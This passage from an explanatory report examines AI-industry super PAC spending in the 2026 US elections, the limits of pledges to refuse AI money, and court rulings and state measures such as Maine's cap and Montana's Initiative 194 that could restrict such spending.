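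The Manhattan primary partly supports him. Voters heard months of argument about a real law, with money on both sides, and then chose a candidate whom neither network had supported. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". An industry that tries to persuade voters accepts a check on its influence that is missing when it privately drafts a bill for a congressional office.

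Primo's argument fits most of the other races less well. The networks mostly avoided opposing each other, and their advertisements rarely mentioned AI, so voters had little chance to judge the arguments about it. He also spoke a month before the complaint about the Delaware companies, and Public First Action's donors were already largely secret. The competition has been mainly between groups with wealthy backers in the AI industry. At the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000 in cash, about an eightieth of Leading the Future's total.

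## What can a pledge to refuse AI money stop?

A pledge to refuse AI money can stop only a small part of it. Most of the industry's election money in 2026 went to super PACs, which cannot legally donate to candidates, so candidates have no donation to refuse. A pledge could still work by making the industry's support embarrassing to receive. A few candidates disowned AI groups in 2026, and OpenAI's president withdrew $25 million from the largest network after pressure from tech workers. But nearly all the candidates that network supported in primaries still won.

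### From "AI money" to one super PAC

On 26 March 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote on X, "Politicians — especially Dems — should pledge not to take AI money," adding that the money would "end up being toxic anyway" (Political Bytes, *AOC Says Politicians, Especially Democrats, Should Pledge Not to Accept AI Money*, 2026). She and Bernie Sanders were already proposing to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress regulates the industry.

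Her post did not define AI money, and a workable definition would be hard to write. The fossil fuel pledge needs a list of companies and a rule about which executives count. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell many things besides AI, and venture capital firms and data centre builders also have a stake in it. A definition broad enough to cover everyone who works in AI would also block donations from tech workers who want stricter rules.

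Other campaigners have a narrower demand, that politicians reject support from Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation. Advocacy organisations wrote to several Democrats in April urging them to do so, according to Axios. The organisers of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, have built a pledge around the same demand.

QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* gives the pledge as "REJECT Leading the Future". The campaign's petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, calls on politicians to reject "all funding from the AI Super PAC Leading the Future" and to "publicly condemn" the super PAC network's attempts to undermine laws that protect Americans from AI.

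More than 50 organisations belong to the coalition, including the climate group Sunrise, the progressive network Indivisible and End Citizens United, which runs the pledge against corporate PAC money. Signers include Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, and candidates such as Tom Perriello in Virginia. In Common Dreams' *Stand With the People* (2026), Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called on all Democrats to refuse the money and said the effort to make the super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, was having an impact.

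The idea has some Republican support too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told the Financial Times that his party should refuse support from political groups backed by tech founders and big companies, according to AI Directory.

### Why the pledge leaves out Public First

QuitGPT calls Leading the Future "the worst of the worst" because it is the largest AI super PAC and draws on some of Donald Trump's biggest donors. Naming one group also makes the pledge easy to understand. The coalition's members want strict AI rules, and Public First, the rival network, spends money to elect people who would write them. A candidate under attack from Leading the Future may need Public First's help, so a pledge against both networks could hurt the side the coalition favours.

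The choice is harder to defend if the aim is to reduce the AI industry's influence on politics. Anthropic, Public First's largest known backer, is a frontier AI developer with a stake in AI rules. Public First supplied most of the $21.3 million that the two networks spent on Alex Bores's primary in Manhattan. Voters of Tomorrow, one of the groups quoted on the campaign's website, objects to "proxy wars between AI companies", which is a reason to refuse money from both networks.

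Candidates' opponents don't always make this distinction either. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina won her primary, but her opponent attacked her for taking Public First's money. In California, a rival of Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's AI transparency law, criticised him over Public First's support, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*.

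The pledge also leaves out much larger sums. Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, gave more than $445 million to Republican campaigns before the midterms (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*), about three times the $140 million that Leading the Future had raised. A pledge that names one network doesn't cover any of Musk's money, though nobody can say how much of it concerns AI because he has many other business interests.

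A pledge against a named group is also easy to get around, because donors can set up another group. Leading the Future already works through Think Big, American Mission, a non-profit called Build American AI and a state committee in Florida. It has also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor there, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A pledge that listed the donors instead would be harder to evade, but it would take more work to enforce.

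### Candidates can't refuse an advertisement

Leading the Future helps candidates by buying advertisements itself. A candidate can disown the ads or ask the group to stop, but the group can ignore the request. The People's Pledge of 2012 imposed a financial penalty for such help, but both candidates had to sign it.

Super PACs may not legally give money to candidates, so a candidate's pledge to reject a super PAC's funding, read literally, rules out only what the law already forbids. In practice, signers can only promise to condemn the group and not to seek its support.

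Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, shows how hard even that can be. In May, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported that Leading the Future was endorsing her, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said that AI needs regulation. The network supported the White House's attempt to override state AI laws, but Hoyle had called that attempt "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal".

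When Transformer asked about the endorsement, Hoyle replied that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Her spokesman said she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when Leading the Future announced it. Transformer then asked the group for comment, and soon after, Hoyle's office sent a new statement, which it revised several times. In the last version, she said the group had endorsed her because it was trying "to build a broader coalition around AI regulation", and that "we" could not ignore the industry.

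Her spokesman also said there was no money to reject, because the PAC had not given her any and, as far as her office knew, had not spent any on her. But the PAC's affiliate, Think Big, had reported spending $292,419 on advertisements for her. Transformer suggests that her staff may not have known the two groups were connected, in which case most voters won't know either.

Nobody has established why Hoyle changed her statement. She may have worried about losing the group's help or making an enemy of it. The Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms* reports that party consultants had been advising Democrats not to antagonise pro-AI groups, even though the party's internal polls showed broad support for tougher rules. She may also have meant what she said about working with the industry, since her later statements still called for federal rules that protect workers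 and consumers. Hoyle was the strong favourite in a safe Democratic seat, and a candidate in a close race would have more to lose by criticising the group.

Hoyle could have refused one thing, the Build American AI questionnaire that her spokesman said she filled out before the endorsement. A pledge could forbid candidates from answering the group's questionnaires, seeking its endorsement or attending its events. A candidate would be able to keep that promise, although the group could still support her based on her record.

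### How much a full refusal would stop

Suppose a candidate refuses all legal contributions from one AI company's PAC and its executives. If 20 executives would each have given the $7,000 maximum and the PAC would have given $10,000, her refusal stops $150,000. That is 0.7 per cent of the $21.3 million that the two AI networks spent on the Manhattan primary.

The answer is very different where AI groups spend less. The table compares the same $150,000 with spending in other races, using figures from Sledge, Common Dreams and Transformer. Except in the Manhattan race, the figures cover only Leading the Future's spending in the spring.

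| Candidate | AI groups' outside spending | $150,000 as a share of that spending |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York (for and against) | $21.3 million | 0.7% |
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Illinois | $1.4 million | 11% |
| Melissa Bean, Illinois | $1.1 million | 14% |
| Ritchie Torres, New York | $982,000 | 15% |
| Val Hoyle, Oregon | $292,419 | 51% |

The example favours the pledge by assuming that all 20 executives want to give this candidate the maximum, that the pledge covers them as well as the PAC, and that none of them sends the money to her party or a super PAC instead. In Richter and Werner's data, chief executives who gave to a candidate gave $1,364 on average. If the 20 executives each gave that much, the refusal would stop about $37,000, including the PAC's money. That is 13 per cent of what Think Big spent on Hoyle and 0.2 per cent of the Manhattan total.

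Other assumptions could understate the pledge's effect. Several AI companies might give, and five giving the maximum would contribute $750,000, or 3.5 per cent of the Manhattan total. A campaign's own money is also worth more than a super PAC's, because the candidate decides how to use it and broadcasters must sell her airtime at their lowest rates shortly before an election. Even if each campaign dollar were worth three super PAC dollars, one company's $150,000 would match only about 2 per cent of the spending in Manhattan.

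A pledge can stop a much larger share of AI money in races that AI super PACs ignore. By June, Leading the Future had spent money in 21 of about 470 House and Senate races. Most members of Congress benefit only from AI election money given directly or through leadership PACs and parties. A pledge that covered companies' PACs and executives would stop all of the direct contributions. Those may matter most for access, because they put the member in contact with a lobbyist or an executive.

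The *Bleeding the Future* pledge would stop none of the $150,000, because it applies only to Leading the Future. Jack Schlossberg's campaign against Bores illustrated this gap. He advertised his refusal of AI PAC money, but Ron Conway, an OpenAI investor who also funds a PAC affiliated with Leading the Future, had donated to his campaign.

### Making the money costly to receive

The pledge's organisers know they can't block the money. QuitGPT says there is "no higher priority than making LTF toxic". If voters punish the candidates the network helps, it has to stop helping them or hide its help.

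The main evidence that voters would do this is an October 2026 poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, an AI accountability group. By Landymore's account of the question, three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres. Charles Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, the allied super PAC, said that AI super PACs were more toxic than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) led with the comparison to AIPAC.

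The sponsor, Guardrails Alliance, had an interest in the result because it benefits when candidates want the industry's help less. In the same month, it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

The question also describes a donation that can't legally happen. Respondents probably imagined a politician accepting a cheque, and they might be more forgiving of one whom a super PAC had praised in ads she never asked for. In a real race, voters would also have to find out who paid for the ads. One place they could look is AI Money Watch, a website where the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress lists Leading the Future's spending in each race.

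The claim about switching parties is the hardest to believe. If a quarter of voters chose candidates this way, AI would have decided almost every close race in the country, but in July Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

Few candidates changed course. Paul Kendrick, who was running for the Illinois House, told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want support from Making Our Tomorrow, one of Meta's super PACs. Hoyle briefly distanced herself. Menendez's staff did not respond when Transformer asked about the endorsement, and a spokesman for Torres did not answer specific questions about it. They had little reason to worry while the network's candidates kept winning their primaries.

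Party strategists seem to think voters' dislike of AI is worth exploiting. In late October, Democrats launched a $4 million ad campaign to test whether anxiety about AI could hurt Republican incumbents in four swing House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Attacks like these make the industry's support politically riskier, even for candidates who have never heard of the pledge.

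In the clearest retreat, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took back $25 million from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, Curi reports. That is about 170 times the $150,000 in the example above. The pressure didn't come from candidates who had signed a pledge, but the case suggests that embarrassing donors may cut the money more than embarrassing candidates does, because only a donor can withdraw a gift.

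Stigmatizing money can also lead donors to hide it. Casar's model is AIPAC, which Sledge reports moved its spending "underground" as its name became a liability. The AI networks already run most of their advertisements on other subjects, under names that don't mention AI. If their support became a serious embarrassment, they could route more money through non-profits that don't have to name their donors, and voters would know even less about who was helping whom.

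### How AI compares with oil and drugs

Campaign Legal Center says AI companies are following oil and drug companies, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. It sees the cryptocurrency industry, which built large super PACs within a few years, as a closer model. The table compares AI with oil and drugs on four factors that affect whether a pledge can work.

| | Oil and gas | Drugs | AI |
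|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Enough to attract more than 5,400 signers | High on drug prices, low on the pledge | Rising quickly from a low base |
| Industry interests | Mostly aligned, apart from cleaner utilities | Largely united against price negotiation | Openly split between two networks |
| Main channels | Direct contributions, lobbying and outside spending | Mostly lobbying | Mostly super PACs in 2026 |
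| Signers' earlier views | Mostly opposed to the industry | Sanders, the only clear signer, was opposed | Mostly opposed to the industry |

**Public attention** helps an AI pledge, because breaking a promise hurts a candidate only if voters care. A Heatmap News poll cited by Common Dreams found that Americans opposed data centres by 71 to 21 per cent, a swing of 49 points in a year. But Blue Rose's research found that AI still ranked low among voters' priorities, and many voters who dislike AI may not choose a candidate because of it. Voters also cared about drug prices, but they did not reward or punish anyone over Sanders's pledge.

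The split in the AI industry makes refusing its money less risky for candidates. A candidate who rejects Leading the Future can hope that Public First or Guardrails Alliance will defend her, much as Virginia legislators who give up Dominion's money can get money from Clean Virginia. Angela Gonzales-Torres, a signer in California, was running against Representative Jimmy Gomez, one of three candidates Guardrails Alliance was spending against. But the split also makes the pledge less useful for ending dependence on AI money, because a signer may come to depend on a different part of the industry. Candidates have no such choice among drug companies, nearly all of which want the same things on prices.

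AI donors' **limited reliance on direct contributions** is a strong reason to doubt that a pledge to refuse AI money would stop much. Oil companies use direct contributions a great deal, so refusing oil money at least closes a major channel. Anthropic set up its corporate PAC only in April 2026, and AI donors have put far more into super PACs and groups that hide their donors, which could keep spending even if candidates kept the pledge perfectly.

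**The signers' earlier views** limit what a pledge can change in all three industries. Markey has written his own AI bills, and Ocasio-Cortez wanted to halt data centre construction before she proposed the pledge. Neither was likely to start voting with Leading the Future if it ran advertisements for them, so their refusal probably doesn't change how they vote. The same was true of most Democrats who signed the fossil fuel pledge, and of Sanders on drug prices.

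AI may still offer a better chance than oil of reaching undecided lawmakers. Republicans and Democrats almost always vote on opposite sides on oil, but on AI, Hawley and Markey both want more regulation, and members of both parties have accepted the industry's help. Hoyle, Torres and Menendez would be more informative signers than Markey. All three have called for regulation and had Leading the Future's endorsement, so pledging to reject the group would require them to give something up.

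## Could the law cap AI companies' election spending?

Under current court rulings, the law can cap what AI executives and corporate PACs give to candidates, but it can't cap what anyone spends independently of the candidates. Federal appeals courts have also blocked caps on gifts to super PACs, which received most of the AI industry's election money in 2026. The Supreme Court has never ruled on those caps, but a case from Maine may reach it.

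### Why the law can limit gifts but not spending

In 1974 Congress capped gifts to federal candidates, campaigns' own spending, and what outsiders could spend to help a candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the caps on gifts and struck down the caps on spending. It reasoned that limiting the money people spend on politics limits how much they can say, because reaching a large audience is expensive. The Court thought a cap on gifts restricts speech much less, since a donor can still show support with a small cheque, and that such a cap is justified because a large cheque may be a bribe.

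The Court has since narrowed the reasons a government may give for any limit. In *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine explained that the only acceptable reason now is preventing quid pro quo corruption (an exchange of money for official acts) or its appearance. Policy capture is much broader, because a lawmaker can hear mainly from donors, or drop an AI bill because she fears a super PAC, without making a deal. A government that defended a cap as protection against capture would therefore probably lose.

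*Citizens United* (2010) extended the freedom to spend to companies and unions. The majority held that independent spending does not corrupt, because a candidate who did not help plan an advertisement gets less value from it and is less likely to have promised something in return. Justice John Paul Stevens warned in dissent that voters would become cynical. The majority answered that a company trying to persuade voters accepts that voters have the final say. David Primo made a similar argument about AI money in 2026.

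A few months later, the federal appeals court in Washington extended the argument in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The court reasoned that if independent spending can't corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently, so the government has no reason to cap the gift. That decision created the super PAC. *Buckley* already allowed Marc Andreessen to spend $25 million on his own advertisements, but *SpeechNow* let him give the same sum to Leading the Future.

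### Party money after June 2026

Congress had also limited how much a party could spend in coordination with its candidates. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down those limits 6–3 in *NRSC v. FEC*, a case brought by Republican party committees and two politicians, including JD Vance.

The limits on coordinated party spending were meant to stop donors from getting round the caps on gifts to candidates. Without them, a donor who had given a candidate the maximum could give a larger sum to the party, which could spend it as the candidate wished. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the majority thought other rules already dealt with this. The caps on gifts remain, money earmarked for a candidate counts towards the cap for that candidate, and parties must disclose their donors. The Court also overruled a 2001 decision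 that had accepted "undue influence" as a reason for limits.

The ruling leaves the contribution caps for individuals and corporate PACs unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). But the caps are much higher for gifts to parties than to candidates. In 2025–26 an individual could give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle and a national party committee $44,300 a year, or $88,600 over two years. The committee may now spend all of that in consultation with a candidate, as long as the donor didn't direct the money to that candidate. An AI executive therefore has a better way to help a candidate who refuses direct contributions. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect parties to become more attractive to donors but think super PACs will stay popular.

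### The ban on gifts from government contractors

A company that holds or is negotiating a federal contract may not give to federal candidates, parties or PACs, including super PACs. In 2015 the appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the ban on gifts to candidates and parties, in *Wagner v. FEC*. The challengers did not contest the ban on gifts to super PACs, so that part is less secure.

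Some frontier AI developers are federal contractors. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the newsletter MF Strategies, which summarized NPR's reporting. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic in a dispute over the use of the company's models in autonomous weapons, according to Oramas (2026), in *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics*.

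The ban covers very little of the AI money spent in 2026 because it applies to the company, not the people who run it. Contractors' employees may give their own money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*, and Leading the Future's largest gifts came from Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans personally. A contractor's corporate PAC may also give, since its money comes from employees. The network's backers do include one company, the AI search firm Perplexity, according to Pigman (2026) in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*. If Perplexity itself gave while it held a federal contract, the gift was illegal.

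A parent company can also avoid the ban on contributions by federal contractors if a subsidiary holds the contracts. In 2014 the FEC dismissed a complaint about Chevron's $2.5 million gift to a super PAC for this reason. The ban doesn't apply to state elections either, so it wouldn't affect Meta's state committees even if Meta were a contractor.

A contractor may not contribute indirectly, but outsiders can't see whether it has done so through a 501(c)(4) group that hides its donors. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action probably fall outside the ban, because the group may not use them to influence elections.

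The penalties are light. Suffolk Construction gave $200,000 to a Democratic super PAC while working on federal contracts and paid a $34,000 fine. The Hamilton Company paid a $56,000 fine for a $300,000 gift, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told the paper that none of his many complaints about indirect gifts had led to enforcement.

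### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024 nearly 75 per cent of Maine voters approved a cap of $5,000 a year on gifts to any PAC for independent spending in state and local races. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and his group Equal Citizens had first tried to put a similar cap on the Massachusetts ballot, but the state's attorney general refused to certify it. Maine does not require that certification, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Appeals court judges seem open to Maine limits on super PAC contributions*.

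Two conservative PACs sued within weeks, and in July 2025 the federal district court blocked Maine's cap. Maine had argued that a politician can trade an official act for a gift to a friendly super PAC, and it cited two criminal cases that alleged such trades. The judge accepted that this could happen. But *Citizens United* had held that the risk was too small to justify limits on independent spending, and she reasoned that a gift to an independent group is one step further from the candidate. Maine also argued that the Constitution's framers worried about officials who depend on anyone other than voters. This "dependence corruption" is much closer to policy capture than a trade of favors is, but the judge said Supreme Court precedent prevented her from considering it.

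The appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026, and its judges seemed more sympathetic. Judge Seth Aframe said that a senator would obviously like the super PAC that supports her to be well funded and "might do something" to make sure it was. Neal Katyal, who represented Equal Citizens, argued that the judges could uphold the cap without touching *Citizens United*, which concerned spending, not gifts.

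Charles Miller of the Institute for Free Speech, which represents the PACs, replied that only money under a candidate's control creates a corruption problem. He said gifts to independent groups buy "simply influence and access", and that the Constitution protects them even if people find them ugly. Reformers worry about that access, but Miller has a strong case under the Court's definition of corruption.

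In one reply, the watchdog group CREW pointed to former senator Bob Menendez. Prosecutors charged him with taking bribes that included gifts to a super PAC, and a court found "ample evidence" that he valued them. That prosecution ended without a conviction, so it shows that such a deal is conceivable but is weak evidence that deals are common. CREW also argued that if political money were simply speech, the government could not ban foreigners' election spending, and the PACs accept that it can. The courts, however, allow that ban because foreigners aren't members of the political community choosing its government. Brett Kavanaugh wrote the leading opinion on the point before he joined the Supreme Court.

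The *NRSC* decision has made Maine's task harder. Kavanaugh wrote in passing in his majority opinion that outside groups "have a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money". "Game over," Miller wrote to the appeals court. Lessig replied that Miller was confusing gifts with spending, and CREW noted that the same opinion relied on caps and earmarking rules that don't apply to super PACs. Kavanaugh's remark does not settle the Maine case, because no super PAC was involved in *NRSC*, but it suggests the majority would lean against Maine.

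The appeals court had not ruled by mid-November, and NOTUS's *Maine Makes Its Legal Case for Kneecapping Super PACs* reported that a decision was likely in November or December. A win for Maine would contradict every other federal appeals court that has considered the question, which would make the Supreme Court more likely to take the case. But a win might not do much to limit AI money. Katyal's best example, quoted by News From The States (2026), is a million-dollar gift to a super PAC set up for a single candidate. Leading the Future and Public First each spread their money over many races, so it is harder to infer a deal with any one lawmaker.

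Maine has a separate ban on election spending by companies in which foreign governments have a substantial stake. The ban could affect AI developers that have taken money from Gulf states' investment funds, but a federal judge permanently blocked important parts of it in autumn 2026, according to Erikson (2026), *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court*.

### Montana changes what a company may do

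In November 2026, Montana voters approved a more radical measure, Initiative 194, by nearly two to one. It rests on the principle that companies exist only because states create them and have only the powers that states grant. An earlier draft, described by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), withdrew every power Montana had granted to corporations and gave back only those needed for business, which did not include political spending.

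The approved version covers companies, trade associations, unions and non-profits, including those from other states that do business in Montana. They may not contribute to candidate elections, support parties or take sides on ballot issues. A violator loses all its privileges to do business in the state, and may regain them only after giving up the money involved and certifying that it complies. That would be far more serious for a large technology company than a $34,000 fine.

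Supporters of Montana's new law say that *Citizens United* protects the right to use a power but does not oblige a state to grant it. The Supreme Court may reject this distinction. *Citizens United* itself rejected the argument that a state can make companies give up free speech in return for the advantages of incorporation, and in 2012 the Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending without hearing oral argument. The Montana Republican State Central Committee and others sued over the new law before anyone had called the result of the vote, arguing that it violates free speech and is too vague to follow, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026).

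The lawsuit was still at an early stage a few days after the election. The campaign's sponsor, the Transparent Election Initiative, says it is also working in Hawaii, Colorado and Pennsylvania. But the ballot language, reproduced in *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans’ support* (Bolton, 2026), exempts individuals and political committees. A founder can still give $25 million to a super PAC, and the super PAC can still buy advertisements in Montana.

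### Congress and the Constitution

On 29 April 2026 the Congressional Progressive Caucus announced a legislative programme that included a cap of $5,000 a year on gifts to super PACs, according to The Washington Times (2026). Representative Summer Lee and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Abolish Super PACs Act three weeks later. The *Abolish Super PACs Act One Pager* from Sanders's office lists AI super PACs as one reason for the bill.

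Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the bill's sponsors will have to introduce it again in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill. Even if it became law, opponents could challenge it in Washington, where *SpeechNow* would require the lower courts to block it. The bill's prospects therefore depend heavily on the Maine case.

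A constitutional amendment would avoid the courts' objections. The usual proposal would let Congress and the states set reasonable limits on raising and spending election money, and some versions would also declare that constitutional rights belong only to human beings. An amendment needs two thirds of both chambers and then the approval of 38 states. The Senate voted 54 to 42 for one version in 2014, which was too few even to end debate. The new Democratic majorities are also far short of two thirds, so no amendment is likely soon. Even if one were ratified, Congress would still have to pass the limits.

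### Which AI money each measure would have stopped

The table shows how each measure would affect three of the largest sums of AI money in the 2026 elections, assuming the measure survives in court and donors don't change their behaviour.

| Measure | Leading the Future: $140 million, mostly personal gifts | Meta's state committees: $65 million planned, company money | Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action: $40 million |
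|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor ban, already in force | Only gifts from companies with federal contracts | None | Probably none, because of the condition on their use |
| Abolish Super PACs Act | Nearly all | None, because federal caps don't cover state races | None of the gifts, but possibly the group's payments to super PACs |
| Maine's cap, copied by every state | None, because it spent on federal races | Nearly all | None |
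| Montana's ban, copied by every state | Only gifts from companies | All | None of the gifts, but the group's own election spending |
| Constitutional amendment | None until Congress passed a cap | None until states passed caps | None until a new law covered such groups |

A cap on gifts to super PACs would make the biggest difference. With a cap of $5,000 a year per donor, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could have given Leading the Future only $40,000 in total over two years.

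Donors would adapt to a cap. They could give $5,000 to each of many new super PACs, unless the law treated related committees as one. They could also buy advertisements directly, as *Buckley* allows individuals and *Citizens United* allows companies to do. Buying directly might still reduce the spending, because the advertisements would have to name the donors. Meta, for example, might hesitate to put its name on an advertisement that it now pays for through a committee called Making Our Tomorrow. Donors could also move the money to 501(c)(4) groups, which Montana's approach covers but a cap on super PACs may not.

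### Incumbents and enforcement

Critics also argue that limits protect incumbents, who are already well known and write the rules. In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits of $200 to $400 per candidate, partly because they could stop challengers from competing. Maine's limit on an individual's gift to a legislative candidate was only $475 for a general election in 2024, according to Fortune's *Super PAC contribution limits approved by Maine voters* (2024), so a challenger there might rely heavily on outside groups.

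The evidence for this objection is weak for independent spending. In La Raja and Schaffner's study, incumbents did about as well with or without state spending bans. AI groups also mostly supported favourites in 2026. But a cap could hurt a candidate like Alex Bores, who was not an incumbent and needed millions from Public First to answer Leading the Future's spending against him. A cap would also have blocked most of the attacks on him, but opponents with rich friends could still have paid for their own.

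Enforcement is a more immediate problem. The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a fine, and it has too few commissioners to cast them. This also weakens the reasoning in *NRSC*, which relied on disclosure and earmarking rules that the same agency has to enforce.

Supporters of limits can reply that a cap on gifts is easier to enforce than most campaign finance rules, because super PACs already report their donors and a $25 million cheque is easy to spot. State laws like Maine's and Montana's don't depend on the FEC. If the FEC fails to act on a complaint and then ignores a court order to do so, federal law also lets the private group that complained sue the alleged violator directly, but that can take years and end long after the election.
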